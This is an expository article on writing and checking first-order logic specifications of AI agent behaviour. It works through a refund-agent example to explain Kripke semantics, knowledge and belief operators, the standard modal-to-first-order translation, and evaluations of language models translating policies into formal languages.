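# Writing and checking first-order logic specifications of AI agent behaviour

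## What it means to specify an agent in first-order logic

A formal specification describes, in a language with exact rules, what a system must and must not do. First-order logic is one such language. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). General-purpose programs can search for proofs and counterexamples in it. An agent is any system that chooses its actions based on the information it has, such as a planning program or a language model with access to a company's payment system. Specifying an agent in first-order logic means writing the requirements on its behaviour in a form that those programs can work on.

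Suppose an operator tells a customer-service agent to issue no refund unless it knows the customer is verified. In symbols this is refund → K_a verified, where a names the agent and K_a reads "agent a knows that". A machine could check whether the rule clashes with the rest of the operator's policy. It could also check whether the rule guarantees that no unverified customer gets a refund, which requires a further assumption. Given an exact enough description of the agent, a machine could check whether the agent ever breaks the rule.

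### Worlds, and truth at a world

The smallest parts of the rule are its atomic statements, *refund* ("the agent issues a refund") and *verified* ("the customer is verified"). Each is true or false, and at this level the logic does not represent any structure within them. A rule covering more than one customer needs a quantifier, as in ∀c (refund(c) → K_a verified(c)), but for now we consider only one customer.

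The arrow is weaker than the English "if". Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on distributed artificial intelligence, warn that p → q is true whenever p is false, whatever q is. So an agent that never refunds anybody satisfies the refund rule.

K_a differs from the connectives because the truth of *verified* doesn't settle the truth of K_a verified, since an agent can know some true things and miss others. The truth of "p and q", by contrast, depends only on whether p is true and whether q is true. Logicians call K_a a modal operator. Modal logic began as the logic of necessary and possible truth. Goldblatt's *Mathematical Modal Logic* describes its present subject as the many constructions that qualify the truth conditions of a statement, including knowledge, belief and time. "Always" and "after the agent does x" are modal operators too.

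The exact meaning of K_a is usually defined using possible worlds. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) say that an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible given its current information. An agent therefore knows more when it considers fewer worlds possible. Their example is someone walking through a sunny San Francisco with no news of the weather in London. This person considers possible some worlds where it is raining in London and some where it is sunny there, but in all of them it is sunny in San Francisco.

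A Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke, turns this into mathematics. It consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation R_a for each agent a, and a record of which atomic statements hold at which world. The relation is a set of arrows between worlds: an arrow from w to v means that at w, agent a considers v possible. Truth at a world then builds up from the atoms:

- An atomic statement is true at w if the record lists it there.
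- "Not φ" is true at w if φ is not true at w, and "φ and ψ" is true at w if both parts are.
- K_a φ is true at w if φ is true at every world v that an R_a arrow from w reaches.

In a model with two dots, w and v, the agent issues a refund at both. At w the person asking is the verified customer, and at v it is an impostor using the customer's name. Nothing in the agent's information separates the two cases, so arrows run between w and v in both directions and from each dot back to itself. The refund rule, refund → K_a verified, is false at w because *refund* is true there but K_a verified would need *verified* to be true at both dots, and it is false at v. The weaker rule refund → verified is true at w, so K_a is needed to rule out refunds that reach the right person only by luck.

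If the agent instead looks up an identity check before paying, we remove the arrows between w and v. At w, the agent now considers only w possible, so K_a verified and the rule are both true there. At v, the agent still pays an impostor without knowing that the person is verified, so the rule is false there until we change *refund* to false at v.

The lookup changed only the arrows, not the atomic facts at w. *Reasoning About Knowledge* has a similar three-world example, in which the same atomic facts hold at two of the worlds but an agent knows one of those facts at only one of the two. A list of atomic facts about the customer and the payment is therefore not enough to evaluate the refund rule.

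### Consistency, consequence and compliance

A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model, and valid if it is true at every world of every model. Two of the operator's questions are about satisfiability or validity, and both involve only formulas.

One is whether the requirements are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together. Say the operator adds "refund every customer who asks", or asks → refund. The two rules are consistent because both hold in a world where nobody asks, and also in one where a customer asks, the agent knows the customer to be verified, and it pays. But if we add an ordinary case in which a customer asks and the agent doesn't know the customer to be verified, no model satisfies everything. The new rule requires a refund, while the other rule allows one only if the agent knows the customer to be verified. It is therefore useful to test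 a policy together with the situations the operator expects, and not just the rules alone.

The other is whether a further property follows from the requirements. The operator presumably cares about refund → verified, which says that no unverified customer gets money. This does not follow from the refund rule. Suppose that at w the agent refunds an unverified customer, and the only arrow from w leads to a world v where the customer is verified and no refund takes place. Let v's only arrow lead back to v. Then K_a verified is true at w although the customer is unverified there, so the agent is certain of something false. The refund rule is true at both worlds, but refund → verified is false at w.

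To exclude such models, we have to assume that every world has an arrow to itself, so that the agent never rules out the way things really are. This requirement on the arrows is a frame condition called reflexivity, and the property follows from it directly. *Reasoning About Knowledge* assumes more for most of its length: the arrows also run in both directions, and any two arrows in a row are matched by a direct arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second. For a deployed agent, though, reflexivity is a substantive claim about its identity checks, and a proof that uses it doesn't apply to the agent if the identity database is full of errors.

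A machine can check consistency and consequence in the same way, because a set of requirements entails a property exactly when the requirements and the negation of the property have no model together. When setting up the check, it matters whether each assumption is global or local. Steen and Sutcliffe (2025), in *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics*, define global assumptions as those that hold at every world of the model, and local ones as those that hold only at the world under discussion. The refund rule is naturally global, while "this customer has asked for a refund" is local. Making the rule global also means that the agent knows it, by the definition of K_a, because the rule then holds at every world the agent considers possible.

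Checking compliance, meaning whether a particular agent satisfies the rule, requires something in which to evaluate the formulas. The classical choice is a transition structure, which explicitly describes the system's states and which states can follow which. Because the refund rule contains K_a, we also need to specify which states the agent can't tell apart. This is sometimes easy, as in an example from *Reasoning About Knowledge* where two players are each dealt one card from a deck of three. There are six possible deals, and a player considers possible exactly the two that match the card in hand. Checking a formula against a given structure is called model checking, and we did this by hand in the exercise with w and v. Without a structure, we can check traces, which are ordered records of individual runs. A trace can reveal a violation, but a thousand traces without violations are evidence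 about those thousand runs, and conclusions about other runs need a further argument.

Theorem proving, by contrast, covers every model of the requirements at once. Uribe, in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, calls model checking and theorem proving the two main approaches to verifying reactive systems (systems that keep responding to their surroundings), and regards their strengths and weaknesses as complementary. Halpern and Vardi (1991) treated them as rivals in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*. The dispute was partly about what knowledge is. Fagin et al. (1994), in *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases*, describe the standard approach in AI, in which an agent knows a fact if the fact is provable from the formulas in its knowledge base. Halpern and Vardi wanted to represent the agent's knowledge by a semantic model instead. For the refund agent,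 the standard approach means trying to derive *verified* from its stored formulas, while Halpern and Vardi's means checking whether *verified* holds in every world consistent with its information.

The two methods are not sharply distinct. If one can describe the agent's states and transitions in formulas, those formulas can be added to the assumptions, and checking compliance then means checking whether the specification follows from the assumptions. Both methods check a description of the agent rather than the agent itself. *Theorem Proving for Verification* (Harrison, 2008) distinguishes the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. It defines formal verification as a proof that a design is correct with respect to a specification, so the proof connects only the design model and the formal specification.

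A learned agent, such as a neural network or a language model, lacks even a design model. Its developers have its numerical weights and records of its runs, but no list of its states and transitions. No one has written down which worlds the agent considers possible either, so the K_a in the refund rule has no defined set of worlds to range over.

### Why translate

A designer who wants K_a, "always" and "after the refund" in one policy may not find a prover that handles that combination. Steen and Sutcliffe list seven provers for modal logics, and say there are significantly fewer for non-classical logics generally than for classical ones. One of the seven, KSP, takes only propositional problems, which rules out quantifying over customers. Two others don't cover K, the basic modal logic with no frame conditions. Leo-III comes closest to full generality, by embedding the modal problem in a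 classical logic. As of version 9.1.0, all 215 non-classical problems in the standard library of test problems use a single modality, so the library has no counterpart to a policy about two agents, or about what one agent knows over time.

Translation gets around the shortage because a Kripke model is already a first-order model. Areces (2018), in *Modal Logics*, points out that the two correspond one to one, with worlds as the objects, each atomic statement as a one-place predicate of worlds, and each accessibility relation as a two-place predicate. "K_a verified is true at w" becomes ∀v (R_a(w, v) → Verified(v)), which contains no modal operator. Feng, Wilk and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Multi-Agent Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief into Decidable First-Order Fragments*, note that translation makes classical provers and model finders such as Vampire, Prover9 and Mace4 usable.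 In simple cases, adding an agent or an action means adding a relation and perhaps some axioms about it, without changing the prover.

Feng and colleagues observe that for agents that can reflect on their own knowledge and ignorance, the standard translation falls outside the fragments of first-order logic in which a procedure is sure to finish. *A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns* (2026) finds a milder problem for time. Within propositional linear time, more complex requirements can still be translated, but the shape of the resulting formulas can change a lot, which can affect how well provers work. The paper keeps temporal logic for writing specifications and treats first-order logic as one way to obtain a proof where practical. The same approach seems right for the refund rule, because an operator can review refund → K_a verified, but few would want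 to review a whole policy written as quantified formulas about R_a.

### Early history

According to the notes in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, G. H. von Wright seems to have been the first to raise the idea of a formal logic of knowledge, in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it in 1962. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* also traces translations of modal languages into classical logic back to the 1950s and 1960s. Feng and colleagues credit what is now called the standard translation to Kit Fine, Johan van Benthem and Charles Morgan, who worked on it in the mid-1970s. Van Benthem's 1976 dissertation, *Modal Correspondence Theory*, deals with which modal formulas have first-order equivalents, while Morgan wanted a computer to produce proofs and reported experiments with two general methods in *Methods for Automated Theorem Proving in Nonclassical Logics*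 (1976).

Robert Moore applied the idea to agents. Moore (1977), *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. The full theory followed in his MIT thesis, which SRI International published in revised form under the same title as Moore (1980). In his central example, a person is physically able to dial the combination of a safe but can't open the safe that way without knowing the combination. Planning programs of the time mostly assumed complete information and had no good way to express this. Moore saw no efficient way to automate deduction in modal logic directly, so he wrote the possible-worlds account of knowledge as first-order axioms. He then identified the possible worlds with the situations before and after an action, so that knowledge and actions were both relations between the same worlds. From general principles he could derive that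 someone holding a piece of paper with the combination written on it can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. Looking up an identity check and then paying a refund has the same form. Moore had not implemented the deduction system and worked its examples by hand.

His 1977 axioms, set out in a University at Buffalo (2003) course handout, make accessibility an equivalence relation, which implies that people always know what they don't know. He rejects that principle in the later report, because someone who wrongly believes P doesn't know P but is unlikely to be aware of it.

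In a 1981 draft, *Formalisms for Reasoning About Knowledge*, John McCarthy gave a reason for using first-order logic, under the slogan "Modality yes, modal logic no". He had been unable to express some facts in his modal formalisms, mainly facts about what people do *not* know. In one version of the three wise men puzzle, where each man must work out the colour of the spot on his own forehead, the solver has to deduce that the first answers will be "no". McCarthy could formalise this only by writing about the accessibility relation directly.

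Moore and McCarthy both wanted a program that could reason about its own knowledge and other people's. Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish this from using the same mathematics to reason about the agent from outside, as its designer does. An agent acting in real time has to reason quickly, which limits what its internal language can express. The designer's language can be richer because the agent never has to reason in it. The operator of the refund agent can ask whether it obeys refund → K_a verified even if the agent contains no formulas and can't prove anything.

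## Turning a written policy into formulas

An operator is more likely to write "refund only verified customers" than refund → K_a verified, so someone has to translate the sentence into the formula. The word "only" means that *refund* goes on the left of the arrow. The reverse, verified → refund, requires the agent to refund every verified customer and doesn't stop it from refunding anyone else.

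The sentence leaves most other choices open, starting with whether the atom *Verified* describes the account or the person typing. If an impostor writes in from a verified customer's account, the atom is true of the account and false of the person, and careful use of K_a won't fix a wrong choice between them. In what follows, *Verified* describes the person.

### True, believed or known

We also need B_a, which reads "agent a believes that". It has the same truth condition as K_a but its own accessibility relation, whose arrows lead to the worlds consistent with the agent's beliefs. The instruction could then mean refund → verified, refund → B_a verified or refund → K_a verified. The following episodes distinguish these formulas.

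| What happens | refund → verified | refund → B_a verified | refund → K_a verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays with no idea who is asking, and the person happens to be verified | obeyed | broken | broken |
| The agent trusts an outdated record and pays someone whose verification has lapsed | broken | obeyed | broken |
| The agent looks up a correct, current record and pays | obeyed | obeyed | obeyed |

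The formula refund → verified protects the operator's money, but an agent can satisfy it by luck. The formula refund → B_a verified requires only that the agent believe verified is true, so an agent that trusted a bad record still complies. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge the agent separately from its database. The formula refund → K_a verified requires the agent to know that verified is true, which rules out both lucky and mistaken refunds, provided that whatever the agent knows is true.

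A harder case is an outdated record that happens to be right. Suppose the customer's verification lapsed, the customer renewed it yesterday, and the agent reads last year's entry. Then *verified* and B_a verified are both true. Most people would deny that the agent knows the customer is verified, but K_a verified is false only if the designer has drawn an arrow to a world where the customer never renewed.

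### Which customer, and when

Quantifiers add a question of scope. Suppose another line of the policy tells the agent to open the daily payout run only if some customer is verified. This could be either of two formulas:

- open → ∃c K_a verified(c): there is a particular customer whom the agent knows to be verified.
- open → K_a ∃c verified(c): the agent knows that some customer or other is verified.

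If a log entry shows only that either Ana or Ben passed the identity check, then somebody passed in every world the agent considers possible, but it was Ana in some worlds and Ben in others. So K_a ∃c verified(c) is true and ∃c K_a verified(c) is false. An agent that opens the run at this point complies only if the policy's formula places K_a outside the quantifier. As long as the same customers exist in every world, the second formula can't be true while the first is false, because an agent that knows Ana is verified also knows that somebody is.

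The refund rule, ∀c (refund(c) → K_a verified(c)), lets the agent refund a customer only if it knows that this customer is verified. A careless translator might instead write ∀c (refund(c) → K_a ∃d verified(d)), which lets the agent refund Ben as long as it knows that someone is verified, even if it doesn't know whether Ben is.

The formula refund → K_a verified constrains only a single state. To cover a whole run, we need an operator such as G ("now and at every later state") from linear temporal logic (LTL). An agent that verifies its first customer but refunds the next without checking satisfies the original formula at the start of the run but violates G(refund → K_a verified).

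The position of G matters too. The formula refund → G K_a verified is too strict, because it requires an agent that has paid someone to know from then on that the person is verified. The agent breaks the rule if the verification lapses a year later. The formula G(refund → K_a P verified), where P means "now or at some earlier state", is too permissive, because it lets the agent pay someone whose verification has expired, as long as the agent knows that the person was once verified.

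Putting G in front of a rule is also weaker than making the rule a global assumption, because G covers only the states that actually follow, not the other worlds the agent considers possible.

### What the axioms commit one to

None of these formulas determines how K_a and B_a behave. For that, logicians choose axioms, each of which matches a condition on the arrows that first-order logic can express:

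- **T:** K_a φ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- **D:** B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ. The agent never believes both a statement and its negation.
- **4:** K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. The agent knows what it knows.
- **5:** ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. The agent knows what it doesn't know.

The introspection axioms 4 and 5 have counterparts for B_a. Every Kripke model also satisfies an axiom named K, like the knowledge operator: K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ). The agent therefore knows all the consequences of what it knows. The usual logic of belief is KD45, named after its axioms. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has T in place of D.

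T can't hold for belief, because it would rule out the outdated record in the table, and refund → B_a verified would then guarantee that nobody unverified gets paid. Belief still needs D, which excludes contradictory beliefs. If an agent had contradictory beliefs, no world would fit them, so it would have no belief arrows. B_a φ would then be true for every φ, and the belief version of the rule would let the agent pay anyone. Introspection is plausible for belief if the agent's beliefs are entries in a store that it can query, since it can then look up whether an entry is there.

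Under KD45, for any statement φ, the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true (B_a φ → φ). If the agent believes φ, it also believes this weaker statement. If it doesn't believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it doesn't, and B_a φ → φ follows because its left side is false. An operator who adds "and only if you are sure your belief is correct" to the rule therefore adds nothing, since even the agent with the outdated record is sure.

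S5 fits when the designer defines knowledge by the information an agent has received, as in the card game of the previous section. The designer draws an arrow between two states whenever the agent has received the same inputs in both. Having the same inputs is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, so T, 4 and 5 hold. But this is idealised knowledge, since the agent must draw every consequence of its inputs and notice every gap in them. For example, the rule ¬K_a verified → escalate sends a case to a human unless the agent knows the customer is verified. Under axiom 5, the agent always knows when this rule applies. A real agent with an outdated record doesn't know the customer is verified and is unaware that it doesn't know. Cases like this led Moore to drop the axiom.

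Combining the logics of knowledge and belief takes care, because the combined axioms can make false beliefs impossible. Suppose K_a obeys S5, B_a obeys KD45, and the agent believes whatever it knows. Suppose we also adopt the natural-sounding principle B_a φ → B_a K_a φ, which says that an agent that believes something also believes that it knows it. If the agent believes φ without knowing it, then by axiom 5 it knows that it doesn't know φ, so it believes that it doesn't know φ. By the added principle it also believes that it knows φ, which contradicts axiom D. Hence B_a φ → K_a φ, and the agent can't have false beliefs. A prover given these axioms would correctly find the belief and knowledge versions of the refund rule equivalent, and the operator would learn nothing about outdated records. Dropping axiom 5 for knowledge blocks the argument.

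### How well language models translate

Few operators write modal logic, so language models are an obvious candidate for writing the formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. Its main figure is that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct on one benchmark. PDDL describes a planning problem in two files, one for the available actions and one for the objects, starting state and goal.

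The figure is old and comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent without any examples and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the task. The models received the actions file and a description in English and had to write the problem file. A program marked each answer by turning it and the reference into graphs, filling in whatever the goal left implicit, and looking for a one-to-one matching of objects that made the graphs identical. GPT-4o's answers were parseable in 96.1 per cent of cases and a planner could solve 94.4 per cent, so about seven in ten answers were well-formed, solvable descriptions of the wrong problem.

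Newer models have nearly closed that gap on the same kind of problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to three attempts each. GPT-5.5 reached 93 to 98 per cent semantic equivalence and Opus 4.7 reached 100 per cent, compared with 27 to 42 per cent for the small gpt-4.1-mini. But Planetarium covers only three classical domains with fixed action descriptions, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out. When Rosa and colleagues moved to problems with durations and numerical quantities, their pipeline accepted 93 to 100 per cent of the two stronger models' answers, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference file. The true error rate on these problems is unclear because the matching is strict and a correct encoding can fail it.

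Sometimes the right answer is that no formula can express a requirement. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 90 goals, half of which the available vocabulary couldn't express. The models were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time, and most of their errors were formulas for inexpressible goals. A model could easily make the same mistake with a policy line such as "use good judgement with distressed customers".

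Temporal logic is closer to what an agent policy needs. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, producing 450 formulas. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Current models probably do better, given how fast the PDDL scores rose.

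One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17 per cent of the translations were right. The typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did. The same mistake turns "no refunds except to verified customers" into verified → allowed, which is true for any unverified customer, even if the agent gives them a refund. Another requirement let the person who started a call talk and everyone else only listen, and many formulas covered just one of the two roles.

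Two recent systems translate whole policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one that converts an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. Gemini 3 Pro proposes rules. A deterministic checker then tests them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second language model judges whether they match the original text. Feedback from both is used in the next round of proposals.

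Mondl and colleagues tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of those rules, and the generated set covers more, though the evaluation doesn't include a count. In replays of recorded runs, the Cedar rules blocked 30 to 58 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks and 72 to 86 per cent of runs on adversarial ones. Among runs that tried to write to a record, they blocked 94 to 100 per cent, including on the ordinary tasks. Some of the rules came from the earlier team's server code rather than the policy text. More importantly, a block rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a rule set that forbade all writing would block every run that tried to write to a record.

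*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a policy. A language model translates the policy piece by piece into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides satisfiability for logic combined with theories such as arithmetic. Three language models then each translate the chatbot's answer separately. By default, the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the solver proves that the answer follows from the policy.

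An and colleagues define their reported soundness of 99.4 per cent as one minus the share of wrong approvals among *all* decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. In 1,689 decisions, theirs approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly, and recognised only 14.9 per cent of the valid answers. This may be a sensible trade-off for a bank, but the 99.4 per cent doesn't measure how many translations were correct.

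PDDL, LTL, Cedar and the solver's input language all lack a built-in knowledge operator, so these results don't measure how often a model would choose correctly between *verified* and K_a verified.

### Catching a well-formed but wrong formula

Proving that formulas are enforced correctly does not show that they match the written policy. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a decision procedure with a correctness proof enforces rules on an agent's tool calls. A language model helped draft those rules and people corrected them by hand, but the proof does not cover that step. *MENTOR* (2026), a similar system, has the same weakness, especially where a rule is ambiguous. The translation from policy to formulas therefore needs its own checks, and three are practical.

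A specification writer can check coverage by numbering the clauses of the written policy and recording which formula expresses each clause and which clause justifies each formula. The record shows which formulas have no basis in the policy and which clauses have no formula, either by omission or because the operator has decided to leave them to other means. Mondl and colleagues label every Cedar rule with its origin in this way. The check is tedious, but it targets missing content, the most common error Newcomb and Ochoa counted, which they found 32 times.

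A coverage check won't reveal that two clauses interact. An and colleagues found an example in an airline's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation had a rule for each, so coverage was complete, but the rules contradicted each other for any passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. The translation should have put the exception inside the general rule, as a further condition on its left side.

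**Example situations.** Somebody who knows the policy, and preferably hasn't seen the formulas, should write down small situations and say whether each one complies. The table above gives three for the refund rule. A solver can then check each example by testing whether the formula is satisfiable together with a full description of the situation. The backwards formula verified → refund fails because it allows the payment to a customer whose verification has lapsed, which the policy forbids.

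The test set needs situations that the formula should allow as well as situations it should reject, or a formula that forbids every refund will pass every test. For rules containing K_a, each situation must also include the worlds that the agent considers possible, because the facts alone don't distinguish a payment that was correct by luck from one the agent knew was correct.

A solver can also produce the examples. In the Amazon service, it generates situations from the formulas and a person judges them. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) automates a similar process, checking a formalisation against concrete instances. Asking a language model whether the formula matches the text is a poor substitute. When Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 outputs by hand, their model critic's verdict matched theirs on 13.

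Another person or model can translate the policy independently, using the same list of atoms. If the two translations are φ and ψ, a prover can check whether φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable. If neither is, the formulas are equivalent. Comparing their text is not enough, because equivalent formulas can be written differently. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT 5.2 had the highest single-attempt accuracy and also varied the most in how it wrote its formulas.

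Any model that the prover finds is a situation in which the translations disagree. Let φ be refund → K_a verified and ψ be refund → verified. With axiom T, φ ∧ ¬ψ has no model, but ψ ∧ ¬φ is satisfied by the lucky payment, where the agent issues a refund and verified is true, but the agent doesn't know it. The operator can decide whether that episode should count as a violation without reading either formula. The comparison is best run with few axioms first, because a strong set can hide a real difference, as happened above when the axioms made belief equivalent to knowledge.

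Some disagreements arise because the policy itself is ambiguous. The airline's document offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that. In An and colleagues' case study, several person-hours of such corrections raised the share of valid answers that the service recognised from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none in a test of 62 answers.

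Agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct than it looks when language models write both versions. When three translations had to agree, the Amazon service still made ten wrong approvals, down from 27. On Newcomb and Ochoa's override requirement, four of the six models never produced a correct formula in five attempts, and the same misunderstanding of the arrow recurred across models. A shared list of atoms can also cause the same error in both translations. If the list defines *verified* as a property of the account, both translations will let the impostor through and the prover will report that they are equivalent.

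## The standard translation, step by step

Once the operator has settled on refund → K_a verified, translating it into first-order logic takes no further judgement. Schmidt and Hustadt, in *First-Order Resolution Methods for Modal Logics*, compare this kind of translation to compiling a program into machine code. The standard translation works through a modal formula from the outside in and copies the definition of truth at a world. It only has to keep track of which variable stands for the world at which each part of the formula must hold.

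### The clauses

We write ST_x(φ) for the first-order formula expressing that φ is true at world x. Its vocabulary has a one-place predicate for each atomic statement and a two-place predicate R_a for each agent a. The clauses are:

- ST_x(p) = P(x), for an atomic statement p
- ST_x(¬φ) = ¬ST_x(φ)
- ST_x(φ ∧ ψ) = ST_x(φ) ∧ ST_x(ψ), and likewise for ∨ and →
- ST_x(K_a φ) = ∀y (R_a(x, y) → ST_y(φ)), where y is a new variable

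Belief has the same clause as knowledge, with its own relation. It also helps to have a clause for ¬K_a ¬φ, "agent a considers φ possible", which becomes ∃y (R_a(x, y) ∧ ST_y(φ)). With → in place of ∧, any world that R_a doesn't reach from x would make the formula true.

For the refund rule, the arrow stays where it is, *refund* becomes Refund(x), and the clause for K_a does the rest:

Refund(x) → ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Verified(y))

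The variable x is free, so the formula has a truth value only once x stands for a particular world. In the earlier model, the agent can't tell the verified customer at w from the impostor at v. The formula is false when x stands for w, just as the modal rule was false at w, because Refund(x) is true, but when y stands for v, R_a(x, y) is true and Verified(y) is false.

With many customers, each predicate needs an extra place for the customer. The rule becomes ∀c (Refund(x, c) → ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Verified(y, c))), assuming that the same customers exist at every world. The earlier difference between knowing of a particular customer that she is verified and knowing that somebody is verified now becomes a difference in the order of two quantifiers:

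- ∃c K_a verified(c) becomes ∃c ∀y (R_a(x, y) → Verified(y, c)).
- K_a ∃c verified(c) becomes ∀y (R_a(x, y) → ∃c Verified(y, c)).

In the second formula, the choice of c can depend on y.

### Why the translation preserves truth

A Kripke model is a structure for this first-order vocabulary, so φ and ST_x(φ) can be evaluated in the same model. The claim is that φ is true at a world w exactly when ST_x(φ) is true with x standing for w. Libal and Volpe (2016), in *Certification of Prefixed Tableau Proofs for Modal Logic*, call this easy to show. We prove it by induction on the length of φ, assuming the claim holds for all shorter formulas, at every world and for any choice of variable.

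If φ is an atomic statement p, the model's record of which atoms hold at w determines the truth of both p and P(x), so they agree. If φ is ¬ψ, then φ is true at w exactly when ψ is not. By assumption, ψ is true at w exactly when ST_x(ψ) is true with x standing for w, so φ is true at w exactly when ¬ST_x(ψ) is. The other connectives work the same way.

Now let φ be K_a ψ. By definition, K_a ψ is true at w exactly when ψ is true at every v that an R_a arrow from w reaches. These worlds may differ from w, which is why we assumed the claim at every world. Since ψ is shorter than K_a ψ, by assumption ψ is true at each such v exactly when ST_y(ψ) is true with y standing for v. So K_a ψ is true at w exactly when, with x standing for w, every value of y that makes R_a(x, y) true also makes ST_y(ψ) true. That is the truth condition of ∀y (R_a(x, y) → ST_y(ψ)), which completes the proof.

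Therefore, φ is satisfiable exactly when ∃x ST_x(φ) is, and valid exactly when ∀x ST_x(φ) is. Frame conditions, such as ∀x R_a(x, x) for reflexivity, become extra premises alongside the translated formulas. Proofs can carry over as well as truth values. Libal and Volpe add annotations to the standard translation that control the order of proof steps. These annotations let a small, trusted checker for classical logic certify proofs in the basic modal logic K.

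### Two agents, two variables

Suppose a second agent, b, reviews refunds, and the operator wants no refund unless b knows that a knows the customer is verified. In symbols this is refund → K_b K_a verified, and its translation is:

Refund(x) → ∀y (R_b(x, y) → ∀z (R_a(y, z) → Verified(z)))

R_b comes first, and R_a then starts from y rather than x, because the formula is about what a knows in each world that b considers possible. Let w be a world where a has looked up the customer's record and pays. Let u be a world with the same customer and payment, except that a skipped the lookup and can't rule out v, a world where the person is an impostor. Agent b can't tell w from u. At w, a knows the customer is verified, and so does b, because the customer is verified at both w and u. But the rule is false at w, because Verified(z) is false when y is u and z is v.

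This translation has three variables, and a fresh variable for every further K would add more. But x plays no part after R_b(x, y), so we can use it again in place of z:

Refund(x) → ∀y (R_b(x, y) → ∀x (R_a(y, x) → Verified(x)))

Each x belongs to the nearest quantifier that binds it, so the two uses don't interfere. In general, we can define ST_x and ST_y in terms of each other, with ST_y(K_a φ) = ∀x (R_a(y, x) → ST_x(φ)). This is safe because only y can be free in ST_y(φ), so nothing inside it refers back to the old x. Two variables are therefore enough for any depth of nesting. Two-variable formulas form a decidable fragment, one of several that Schmidt and Hustadt list as decidable by resolution, the method behind many first-order provers. The guarantee covers the translated formula but not every frame condition one might add to it. Transitivity, for instance, relates three worlds and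 so needs a third variable.

The translation is also short. An atomic statement becomes one predicate with one variable, and K_a becomes a quantifier, a relation and an arrow. No clause of the translation copies a part of the formula, so the length of the output grows in proportion to the length of the original, and Schmidt and Hustadt note that a program can compute it in linear time. Expanding "if and only if" into two arrows can break this proportion, because it copies both sides. If n of them are nested, the innermost formula can appear 2^n times.

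A short formula can still be hard to prove. Schmidt and Hustadt report that a prover's performance depends heavily on the translation used, and they survey several alternatives to the standard one. In the semi-functional translation, "considers possible" introduces a function that picks out the accessible world, while K_a keeps its usual clause. For a single agent whose knowledge obeys S5, the frame conditions on R then reduce to the statement that every world is accessible from every world.

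### Standing rules and particular facts

The translated rule still has a free x, and how we handle it depends on whether the premise is global or local. A standing rule ρ holds at every world, so it becomes ∀x ST_x(ρ). A fact about the present case holds at one world, so we can replace x with a constant, as in Asks(here). Schmidt and Hustadt give a general method for testing whether φ can be true somewhere while the standing rules hold everywhere. We conjoin the frame conditions, ∀x ST_x(ρ) for each standing rule ρ, and ∃x ST_x(φ), and test the result for satisfiability. To test whether a goal follows, we take φ to be the facts of the case together with the negation of the goal.

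If R_a is reflexive and the refund rule is a global premise, the operator can show that the reviewer b knows that only verified customers get refunds, or K_b (refund → verified). The rule holds at every world y that b considers possible, so if there is a refund at y, the customer is verified at every world that a considers possible from y. Since R_a is reflexive, y is one of those worlds, so Verified(y) is true.

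If the operator enters the rule only as ST_here(refund → K_a verified), the proof fails. In one countermodel, there is no refund at *here*, so the rule is true there, but an R_b arrow leads to a world where agent a pays an impostor. A model finder would return this model, and the operator might conclude that the policy is too weak when the only fault is a missing ∀x. Adding K_b (refund → K_a verified) as a local premise would repair this proof, but a goal about what agent a knows that agent b knows would need another premise.

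In first-order logic, the difference is where the brackets go. The formula ∀x (ST_x(φ) → ST_x(ψ)) means that ψ holds wherever φ does. The formula (∀x ST_x(φ)) → (∀x ST_x(ψ)) means only that if φ holds everywhere, so does ψ. The first implies the second, but the second can be valid when the first isn't.

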